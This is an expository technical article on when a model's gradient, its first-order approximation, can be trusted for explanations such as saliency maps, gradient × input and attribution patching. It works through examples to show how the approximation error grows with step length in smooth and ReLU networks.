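# When a First-Order Approximation of a Model Can Be Trusted to Explain It, and How Its Error Grows with Distance

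## What a gradient says about a model, and what explanations ask of it

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a score. To explain a particular score, researchers often start from the model's gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each number in the input changes. The gradient describes the model exactly only for vanishingly small changes, but researchers also use it to explain the effects of larger ones, such as removing a patch of a photograph or replacing a word in a sentence. How far to trust these explanations depends on how much the gradient changes between the original input and the altered one.

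### The model, the step and the remainder

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and returns a single number. In a medical model, the features might be clinical variables and the output the evidence for a disease. In one of the paper's worked examples, the features describe a sample of concrete (its cement, water and age) and the output is its strength. For a photograph, the features are the pixels' brightness values.

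A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called its logit, and the analyst picks the class to explain. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, adjusted images to increase the logit of a chosen class. They used the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

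Deep networks compute these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of ReLU is therefore one for positive inputs and zero for negative inputs.

The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry per feature, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ alone changes. The input at which the analyst computes it is the reference input. The step, δ, is the change from the reference input to the point where the analyst wants a prediction, and the length of the step is the distance. The first-order approximation extends the rates at the reference input in a straight line:

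f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The predicted change, ∇f(x)·δ, is the sum of each partial derivative times the matching entry of the step. The remainder is the true output minus the first-order approximation. The relative error is the size of the remainder divided by the size of the predicted change. Zhang and Wang (2026) use the same ratio in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, their study of gradient estimates inside language models, because dividing by the true change would require running the experiment that the estimate is meant to replace.

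For example, the two-feature function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂ has an output of 6 at the reference input (2, 1). Its partial derivatives there are 2x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ = 2.

| Step δ | Predicted change | True change | Remainder | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 3% |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 9 | 2 | 29% |
| (−2, −1) | −12 | −6 | 6 | 50% |
| (0.2, −0.5) | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 | undefined |

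The step (1, 1) is ten times as long as (0.1, 0.1) and leaves a remainder a hundred times as large, which is the usual pattern for smooth models. Direction also matters. For the step (0.2, −0.5), the predicted changes from the two inputs cancel, so the gradient predicts no change overall. The remainder is tiny, but the relative error is undefined because its denominator is zero. In such cases, Zhang and Wang bound the absolute error instead.

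The choice between logit and probability can matter more to a gradient's accuracy than anything in the network. Suppose a two-class classifier's winning logit leads by 5, which gives a probability of 99.3%, and the lead is a linear function of the input. A change to the input that reduces the lead to zero lowers the probability by 49 percentage points, to 50%. The gradient of the lead predicts the loss of the lead exactly, but the gradient of the probability at the starting point predicts a fall of only 3.3 points.

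### Why explanations use the gradient

One reason explanations use gradients is that they take little computation. An analyst could estimate the partial derivatives by nudging one feature at a time and rerunning the model, but n features would take n + 1 runs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,177 runs with one feature per pixel. Nudging is also inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that a very small nudge magnifies rounding error and a larger one introduces approximation error. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, works backwards from the model's output to its input and computes the whole gradient, exactly up to rounding. This takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one run, however many features there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015)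 puts that multiple below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Backpropagation does need extra memory, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations in the model.

The gradient is exact, but predictions made from it need not be. Still, no other linear description predicts better near the reference input. If we replace the gradient with a different list of slopes, w, the error becomes the remainder plus (∇f(x) − w)·δ. Where f is differentiable, the remainder shrinks faster than the distance, while the extra term shrinks only in proportion to it. So in any direction where the two sets of slopes give different predictions, the gradient has the smaller error once the step is short enough.

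"Short enough" does not specify a distance, and at a given distance other slopes may be more accurate. For the step (1, 1) in the table, the gradient at the reference input predicts a change of 7, while the slopes at the halfway point, 6.5 and 2.5, give the true change of 9. Some methods therefore average gradients along the path. In deep networks, the gradient's useful range can be short. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to the image classifier VGG-16 and tracked its output for "barbell". The gradient changed much more quickly from frame to frame than the output did.

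People can follow a sum of separate contributions, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why explanation methods of many designs all make the model linear in some way. In the concrete-strength example, the explanation is that too little cement and too young a sample lower the predicted strength, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly makes up for it. Each contribution is a slope times the feature's difference from a reference value, so a feature contributes only if both are nonzero.

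### Rate, ranking and removal

Two of the simplest explanations use the gradient directly. A saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of the partial derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's signed partial derivative by the feature's value. Researchers use these numbers to answer three different questions.

The gradient is the exact rate at which a model's output changes at a given input. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give adversarial perturbations as a practical use, because an attacker trying to disrupt a classifier with the smallest possible change to its input needs to know which changes move the score fastest.

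Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance, and treated the network as approximately linear near the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that this reasoning fails even for a linear model. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so its saliency map cannot depend on what the image contains. The map ranks pixels by how sensitive the classifier is to them, regardless of what they show.

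Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if a feature were absent, with zero standing for absence. Removing feature i is a step of −xᵢ in that feature alone, so the predicted change in the output is −xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and gradient × input is the predicted fall. Fong and Vedaldi derive the same formula by multiplying the image by a mask with one entry per pixel and differentiating with respect to the mask at the point where every entry is 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call gradient × input a term of an expansion around the origin, but their formula uses the gradient at x, so the reference input is x and the step runs from x to the origin.

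Ancona and colleagues separate these questions with a linear model, which has no remainder. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow in ten years to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes show where to put the next dollar, and the slope for x₂ is almost ten times that for x₁. But if the investor had put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the ranking by contribution would be reversed, with $105,000 of the final $115,000 coming from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. A better approximation would not reconcile the two rankings, because both are exact and they measure different things. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) accordingly recommends comparing explanations of sensitivity separately from explanations of contribution.

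In a nonlinear model, the approximation adds its own error, which can affect the ranking and the amounts unequally. In the two-feature function above, gradient × input at (2, 1) is 2 × 5 = 10 for x₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 6 to 4. The ranking is therefore right, but the amount for x₁ is two-thirds too large, and the two attributions add up to 12 when the output is only 6. (The true falls do not add up to 6 either, because each removal also removes the product x₁x₂.) This error is harmless if someone only wants to decide which feature to inspect first, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how much of the score x₁ accounts for. Sarpong and Commey describe the typical user as asking both which features mattered and by how much.

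The ranking can fail too. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both of its inputs move from 0 to −1. At (−1, −1) its ReLU is inactive, so both partial derivatives are zero and neither input gets credit for the fall. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a similar example with one variable, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The paper uses it to motivate a requirement that a gradient alone does not meet: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

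### How long the steps are

The steps that explanations imply differ enormously in length:

- a slight change to a pixel
- the deletion of a patch of an image
- the replacement of a word
- the replacement of an activation, one of the intermediate results inside the network

Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a pixel whose red value goes from 232 to 233, the smallest change that an ordinary image file allows, while the model's "cat" score goes from 96.5% to 96.4%. A first-order approximation works well for a change this small. But if an analyst uses the same rate to predict the effect of reducing the red value to zero, the step is 232 times as long and in the opposite direction. The predicted cat score rises by 23 percentage points, to an impossible value of almost 120%.

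Deleting a patch changes many pixels by amounts like that at once. Occlusion measures the effect directly by covering the patch, rerunning the model and recording the fall in the score. There are several ways to cover a patch, and Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. Each produces a different image, and so a different step from the same reference input. The result also depends on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, occlusion picked out the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large.

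Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, and replacing one word with another means jumping from one list to the other. An analyst can compute the model's output at points in between, but those points don't correspond to any word. The two words determine the size of the jump, so the analyst can't shrink it to make the approximation more accurate.

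### Activations as inputs

The same mathematics applies to changes made inside a network. We can cut the network at some layer, as Mucsányi and colleagues do, and write it as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is everything before the cut and h is everything after it. The activation z = g(x) is the input to h, so we can define the gradient of h at z, a step from z to another activation, a first-order approximation and a remainder as before.

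Zhang and Wang apply the first-order approximation to a single component of a language model, such as one neuron or one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text). They hold the rest of the computation fixed and write the score as a function M(a) of that component's activation a. Running the model on two matched inputs that differ in, say, one name gives two activations, a and a + δ. Activation patching replaces a with a + δ and measures the true effect, M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates that effect as ∇M(a)·δ. The difference between the true effect and the estimate is the remainder.

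The approximation again saves compute. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, whereas one backward pass produces the gradients for all of them. Because the analyst obtains both activations by running the model, nonlinearity in the layers before the component adds nothing to the remainder. All of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change in activation, whose size is determined by the two inputs.

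## Smooth models: the error grows with the square of the step

In the earlier example, x₁² + x₁x₂, a step ten times as long left a remainder a hundred times as large. The gradient changes more over a longer step, and that change also acts over a greater distance, so the error grows with the square of the step's length.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose we move from the reference input x to x + δ in a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1 along the way. At each point the output changes at a rate equal to the gradient there times the step. Adding up these rates gives the exact change:

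f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt

The first-order approximation uses ∇f(x) all the way along. Subtracting it leaves the remainder:

R = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x)]·δ dt

The remainder is therefore the average change in the gradient along the step, times the step. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on feature selection, starts from the same integral to bound the error of its first-order attacks.

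To turn this into a bound, we need to know how fast the gradient can change. The Hessian, ∇²f, is the matrix of second derivatives, and its norm is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. If that norm is at most H everywhere on the segment, then by the fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most H·t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. Multiplying by ‖δ‖ and averaging over t, which contributes a factor of one half, gives

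|R| ≤ H‖δ‖²/2

In *GAUGE*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for a classifier when they replace the internal representation of, say, an image patch with zeros. They start from another form of Taylor's theorem, in which the remainder is exactly ½ δᵀ∇²f(ξ)δ for some point ξ on the segment. They note that the bound depends only on the curvature along the segment, so the model may bend sharply elsewhere. The bound requires second derivatives along the whole segment, but a ReLU network has none at its kinks.

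The two-feature function has the same Hessian everywhere, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) and norm 2.41. For the step (1, 1), the bound is 2.41 and the true remainder is 2. For the step (0, 1), the bound is 1.21 but the true remainder is zero, because the function is linear in x₂. The bound is calculated for the worst direction, so it can be much larger than the true remainder in other directions.

The error bound can also become too loose to use when a model has many features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider attribution methods that meet three common requirements: the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and a baseline, a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions. They prove that, for a smooth model, any such method returns the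 gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a correction. Their bound on the correction is proportional to the largest Hessian norm and to the number of features. It depends on the number of features because this equals the squared distance between opposite corners of the input space when each feature ranges from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the bound is too loose to be informative unless the curvature is very small.

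### The reliable radius

Relative error is usually the more useful quantity. We can write the step as ru, where u is a direction of length one and r is the distance. The gradient predicts a change of r∇f·u. For a short step, the remainder is close to ½r² uᵀ∇²f u, which uses only the curvature at the reference input in the direction of travel. Dividing one by the other gives

relative error ≈ r |uᵀ∇²f u| / (2|∇f·u|)

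so doubling the distance doubles the relative error. If τ is the largest relative error that an analyst will accept, the reliable radius is

r ≈ 2τ |∇f·u| / |uᵀ∇²f u|

At (2, 1), the two-feature function has a slope of 4.95 and a curvature of 2 in the direction (1, 1). With a tolerance of 10%, the reliable radius is 0.495, which is a step of 0.35 in each feature. The gradient predicts a change of 2.45 for that step, and the true change is 2.695.

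A short radius can mean that the model curves sharply or that its slope in that direction is small. The radius is zero in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, such as the direction of the step (0.2, −0.5) in the same example.

The formula takes little computation to apply. The Hessian for a photograph with 150,528 values has almost 23 billion entries, but the formula needs only the number uᵀ∇²f u. Backpropagation can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, as Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. Zhang and Wang compute the same ratio inside language models to flag unreliable estimates.

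*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) defines normalised curvature as the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. In the direction of the gradient, the reliable radius is at least 2τ divided by the normalised curvature, to leading order. The paper reports an average normalised curvature of 271 for the loss of a ResNet-18 image classifier on the CIFAR-100 test set, with ReLU replaced by a close smooth approximation so that second derivatives exist. If this average is typical, a relative error below 10% is assured only for steps shorter than about 0.0007. In the same experiments, adversarial steps of length 0.05, about seventy times as long, lowered accuracy from 77% to 60%.

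Much of that curvature was unnecessary for accuracy. When the researchers trained the network with penalties on its curvature and the size of its gradient, normalised curvature fell to 25, which increases the assured radius to about 0.008. Accuracy was 77.3%, against 77.4% for the standard network, but training took about three and a half times as long.

Their analysis also shows how depth can add curvature. In a chain of one-variable functions, the relative curvature of the whole is at most a sum in which each layer contributes its own relative curvature times the slopes of the layers before it. If an early layer doubles differences in its input, every later layer receives a step twice as long.

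### What the cubic term adds

The radius formula uses the curvature at the reference input for the whole step. If the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the quadratic term can differ from the remainder by up to ρr³/6 over a step of length r. The formula is therefore reliable only while ρr/3 is small compared with the curvature in the direction of the step.

A useful value of ρ is hard to find for a deep network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which uses a second-order approximation to prune networks, derives one from the weights of the layers that follow the unit. An analyst can compute this value for a trained network, but it is a product of the layers' norms and so grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a deep network, the resulting error bound may be far larger than the actual error.

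The cubic term is also the leading error term wherever the curvature along the step is zero. The radius formula then divides by zero and returns an infinite radius, although the model may be far from linear. A common example is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts the logit z of a two-class model into a probability. At z = 0, its slope σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 and its second derivative is zero.

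| Starting logit | Step | Predicted probability | True probability | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 8% |
| 0 | 4 | 1.500 | 0.982 | 52% |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 11% |
| 6 | −6 | 0.983 | 0.500 | 3,260% |

Near a logit of 0, the first term the gradient leaves out is −z³/48. The relative error is about z²/12, so it grows with the square of the step. This gives a 10% radius of 1.10, close to the exact value of 1.17.

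Adding the cubic term improves the prediction for a step of 1 but not for a step of 4, where it changes the prediction from 1.5 to 0.17. Further terms do not help at 4 either, because the series converges only for steps shorter than π. To know what happens at a distance of 4, an analyst has to evaluate the function there, or at least at a point closer to it than the starting point.

### Saturation

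At a logit of 6 the probability is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. The gradient predicts that a step of −6 will lower the probability by 0.015, but it actually lowers it by 0.498. The predicted probability of 0.983 has a relative error about sixty times greater than that of the prediction of 1.5, but the error is harder to notice because 0.983 is a plausible probability and 1.5 is impossible.

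This is saturation, in which the output barely responds to small changes, although a large change would move it. The curvature at a logit of 6 is also tiny, about 0.0025, but relative error depends on the ratio of curvature to slope. The slope is about as small, so the ratio is almost one and the 10% radius is about 0.2. At a logit of 1.3, where the logistic function bends most, the curvature is 39 times greater but the slope is 68 times greater, so the radius is longer, at about 0.35.

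The curvature at the reference input also does not predict how large the error will become over a long step. Adding the quadratic term raises the predicted loss of probability from 0.015 to 0.059, still only an eighth of the true figure. The Hessian bound holds if H is the largest curvature anywhere on the segment, 0.096. But it then limits the error only to 1.73, which is not useful because a probability can never change by more than 1.

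### Logit, probability or loss

In the earlier two-class example, the winning logit's lead was a linear function of the input, so the gradient predicted changes in the lead exactly. It only approximates changes in the winning class's probability p and in the usual training loss, the cross-entropy −log p. The table compares all three outputs, starting from a lead, or margin, of 6.

| Output explained | Change in margin | Predicted change in output | True change | Relative error |
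|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0% |
| Probability | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0042 | 71% |
| Probability | −6 | −0.015 | −0.498 | 3,260% |
| Loss | −1 | +0.0025 | +0.0042 | 71% |
| Loss | −6 | +0.015 | +0.691 | 4,560% |

Shi and colleagues use the predicted class's logit rather than the loss because the gradient of the loss can make important parts of the input look irrelevant when the model is confident. That gradient includes the difference between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, which is close to zero for a confident model.

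*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives a good argument for using the gradients of probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can give identical probabilities around an input and yet have very different logit gradients. In the extreme case, a feature that raises every logit equally has a large logit gradient but no effect on the classification. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients and works poorly when those gradients vanish.

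The margin avoids both problems, because a shift common to both logits cancels and the margin itself doesn't saturate. With two classes, it equals the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. With more than two, a common shift still doesn't change the log-odds of a class, but they have some curvature because they depend on the log-sum-exp of the other classes' logits.

At a single input, the gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds differ only in scale, because each of these quantities depends on p alone, so they rank the features identically. But if a method adds gradients from several inputs or predictions, the scale factors act as weights and can change the ranking. In preliminary tests by Lerma and Lucas, switching between probability and log-probability made a barely visible difference to Grad-CAM, which uses one gradient, but changed the maps from a variant that sums gradients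 along a path.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the effect in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, to produce three rankings of the words and word fragments in each prompt, by their attributions to the answer's logit, log-probability and probability. The rank correlations between these rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. As with the two rankings of the investments, a better approximation would not necessarily make these rankings agree more closely.

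The weighting matters even more when a method combines many predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a language model's answers back to the training documents from which it learned the facts. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters instead of its input, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is still (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. When a method adds up the gradients for all the tokens in a document, the tokens that the model predicts with confidence contribute almost nothing to the total, even if they state the fact in question.

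To test this, they trained the model Qwen3.5-4B on documents containing invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each fact it learned. In one setting, each fact appeared in 50 documents, and the training data also included misleading documents. A simple comparison of gradients placed 1% of the right documents in its top 50 with cross-entropy and 35% with the log-odds.

### Confident predictions and the curvature of the loss

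Singla and colleagues studied whether curvature makes any difference to saliency maps. Between the kinks of a ReLU network, every logit is a linear function of the input, so the loss curves only because of the softmax. This allowed them to write its Hessian in closed form:

∇²L = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Here p is the list of class probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities, and each column of W is the gradient of one logit. They also prove that this Hessian never has a negative eigenvalue. So between kinks, the true loss is never below its first-order approximation, and the gradient understates increases in the loss and overstates decreases.

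Their main theorem concerns a classifier with many classes that gives one class a probability close to 1. If g is the gradient of the loss, the Hessian is then approximately ggᵀ/(1 − p), where p now stands for the probability of that class. Almost all the curvature lies in the direction of the gradient itself, so including it lengthens the explanation without turning it. (With two classes this is true at any level of confidence, because the matrix in the middle of the formula has only one nonzero eigenvalue.)

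They checked the prediction on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet-50. For each photograph, they computed one explanation from the gradient alone and another that also used the Hessian. The two explanations were nearly the same for confident predictions and often quite different for unconfident ones. A network with sigmoid units, which is not made of linear pieces, showed a similar pattern.

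The researchers scaled both explanations to the same length before comparing them, so the experiment does not show that second-order effects are small when a model is confident. Scaling is reasonable for a saliency map, which shows only relative importance, but it discards any difference in size. Their formula gives the size of the quadratic term, which is (g·δ)²/(2(1 − p)) for a step δ. Dividing by the predicted change, g·δ, gives a relative error of about |g·δ|/(2(1 − p)). By the identity that Yu and colleagues use, |g·δ| is 1 − p times the predicted change in the log-odds. The factor 1 − p cancels, so the relative error is about half the predicted change in the log-odds, however confident the model is.

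An exact calculation for the two-class case confirms this. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m. Its slope has size 1 − p and its curvature has size p(1 − p). Both shrink towards zero as confidence rises, and their ratio approaches one. The table shows the results for a step that reduces the margin by 1.

| Starting margin | Probability | Predicted rise in loss | True rise | Relative error |
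|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.119 | 0.186 | 56% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0180 | 0.0304 | 69% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.00247 | 0.00424 | 71% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000454 | 0.0000780 | 72% |

At high confidence, the loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin, and the relative error of a step s towards the boundary approaches (eˢ − 1 − s)/s. For a step of 1, the error is e − 2, or 72%, of which the quadratic term accounts for 50 percentage points. The error stays below 10% only if the step changes the margin by less than about 0.19. As confidence rises, the absolute error becomes negligible, but so does the effect the analyst is trying to estimate.

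This account fits an observation that Srinivas and colleagues left unexplained. In their standard ResNet-18, the average gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%. Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training images. If confidence scales both derivatives down by the same factor, both norms should be smaller on training images, but their ratio, the normalised curvature, should stay the same.

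### Measuring the distance to a decision boundary

The same approximation gives an estimate of how far an input is from a classifier's decision boundary, where its two leading scores are equal. Dividing the gap between the scores by the length of the gap's gradient gives the distance at which the gap would close if its slope never changed. Saturation makes this estimate too large. At a logit of 6, extrapolating the probability's slope puts the 50% point about 200 units away, but it is only 6 units away. If the score starts out steep and flattens on the way to the boundary, the estimate is too small.

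Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared such estimates with distances they found by numerical optimisation. They trained a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers and a smooth, S-shaped activation function to tell ships from planes in the CIFAR-10 image collection. Its input was 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise an image's pattern at different scales, and it classified 84% of the test images correctly. For each image, they searched for the closest point at which the two classes had equal probability. Such a search cannot guarantee finding the closest point, but several algorithms almost always gave the same result.

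The first-order estimates were generally too short, especially for images farther from the boundary. They were too short by a factor of about 2 at true distances below 0.01, and by a factor of 20 or more in some cases at greater distances. For scale, two images that the paper discusses were 0.18 and 2.14 from the boundary. By Taylor's theorem, the factor approaches 1 as the distance shrinks, so a factor of 2 below 0.01 suggests that the reliable radius for those images was even shorter. If an estimate along the gradient's direction is 20 times too short, the slope at the image is 20 times the average slope between the image and the boundary.

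These figures come from one small network with an unusual activation function and may not carry over to others. Saturation of the final probability would make gradients understate large effects, but the error can also run in the opposite direction, as it does here, so an analyst cannot correct for it by assuming that gradients always understate large effects.

The direction of the gradient was much more useful than its length. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed that direction from each image, running the network along the way until the classification changed. The distance they found was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point. This search takes little computation, but it failed for 7% of the images because the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary. The angle between the gradient and the direction of the closest boundary point tended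 to increase with distance.

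## ReLU networks: exact up to the first boundary, then not

In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit stays constant as the input moves a short distance and then jumps, whereas in a smooth model it starts to change as soon as the input does. The first-order approximation of a ReLU network therefore has no error until the first jump. Beyond it, the error depends on where the jumps lie, how large they are and whether they cancel.

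### One linear function per region

At any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on the sign of its weighted sum. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use this to write the whole network as a single linear function. For two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the logits are

f(z) = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁z + constant

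Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The same formula holds for every input z that leaves all the units in the same state, and these inputs make up a linear region. Each unit adds one condition, that its weighted sum keeps its sign, so the region is a convex shape with at most one flat face per hidden unit.

The gradient is constant inside a region, so the Hessian is zero there. The radius formula for smooth models would therefore give an infinite reliable radius at almost every input, even one very close to a boundary.

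Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, searched for the point near a photograph where the network's gradient differed most from its gradient at the photograph itself. The usual method, following the slope of the quantity being maximised, requires the Hessian, which is zero wherever it is defined in a ReLU network. They used a genetic algorithm instead, which needs only the gradients at the points it tries.

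### Adding up the jumps

Suppose we move from the reference input in a fixed direction and cross boundaries at distances t₁, t₂ and so on. At boundary i, the slope in the direction of travel changes by aᵢ. That change then acts over all the distance still to come, so after a total distance t the remainder is

R(t) = Σ aᵢ(t − tᵢ)

with one term for each boundary crossed. The formula is exact. A small jump near the start can matter more than a large one near the end.

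To use it, an analyst has to know where the boundaries are. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm called ExactLine that finds every boundary on a line between two inputs. They illustrate it with a toy network that takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and an additional premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)

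premium = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

The applicant is 20, earns $30,000 and expects a steady rise to $50,000 by the age of 30. ExactLine works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted sums at both ends of the line. They are −1 and 4 at age 20, and 2 and −2 at age 30. Weighted sums turn straight lines into straight lines, so the values in between need no further computation.
2. Find where each sum crosses zero. The sum for the score rises from −1 to 2 and crosses a third of the way along. The sum for the premium falls from 4 to −2 and crosses at two-thirds.
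3. Cut the line at these points, which correspond to ages of 23⅓ and 26⅔. The network is linear on each of the three pieces.
4. If there are more layers, treat each piece as a new line, repeat the procedure in the next layer and transfer the new cuts back to the original line.

The table compares the network's outputs with predictions from its gradient at age 20.

| Age | Predicted score | True score | Predicted premium | True premium |
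|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 23⅓ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 26⅔ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The score's slope jumps from 0 to 0.3 a year at age 23⅓. Age 30 is 6⅔ years later, so the remainder there is 2. The premium's slope jumps by 0.6 a year at age 26⅔, which is 3⅓ years before age 30, so its remainder is also 2. The premium's relative error is 33%. The score's relative error is undefined because its gradient at age 20 is zero.

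In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of ReLU layers. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units stay in one state along the whole line, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. The output is linear between cuts, so running the network only at the cuts gives the exact remainder everywhere on the line.

### Two growth laws

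A simple model shows how the error might grow when a step crosses many boundaries. Suppose boundaries fall at random along the line, averaging λ per unit of distance, and each jump's size and sign are independent of its position and of the other jumps. A jump of size a at distance s adds a(t − s) to the remainder, or subtracts it if the jump is negative.

If all the jumps have the same sign, their contributions add up. The average remainder is

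λa ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) ds = λat²/2

This is the error of a smooth function with curvature λa, because many small kinks in the same direction approximate a smooth curve over distances much larger than the gaps between them.

If positive and negative jumps are equally likely, the contributions average to zero, but any particular line still has an error. Its average square is

λa² ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)² ds = λa²t³/3

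so the typical remainder, measured as the root mean square, is a√(λ/3) times t^1.5. For a step ten times as long, the error is 100 times as large under the t² law and 32 times as large under the t^1.5 law.

The table gives an example with a starting slope of 1, jumps of size 0.1 and an average of 100 boundaries per unit of distance.

| Distance | Average number of boundaries | Relative error if jumps share a sign | Typical relative error if jumps cancel on average |
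|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 500% | 58% |

The two laws barely differ while there is only one boundary to cross. Halving the acceptable relative error halves the reliable radius under the t² law but cuts it to a quarter under the t^1.5 law.

Which law fits better depends on the signs of the jumps. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit with a positive output weight always causes a positive jump, because it either starts raising the output or stops lowering it. The jumps therefore share a sign if all the output weights are positive, and tend to cancel if the weights are a random mixture of positive and negative. In a deeper network, the jump has the same sign as the output's gradient with respect to the unit that switches, taken at the crossing.

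Training can make the jumps in the gradient point the same way, because a ReLU network has to bend in the same direction many times to fit a curved function. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a small network on a function curved on one half of its domain and flat on the other. The boundaries were much denser on the curved half.

Theory supports the t^1.5 law for untrained networks with one hidden layer. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied randomly initialised networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They proved that the gradient of a network with one hidden layer approaches Brownian motion, the path of a random walk with very small steps, as the layer grows. The typical remainder then grows as t^1.5.

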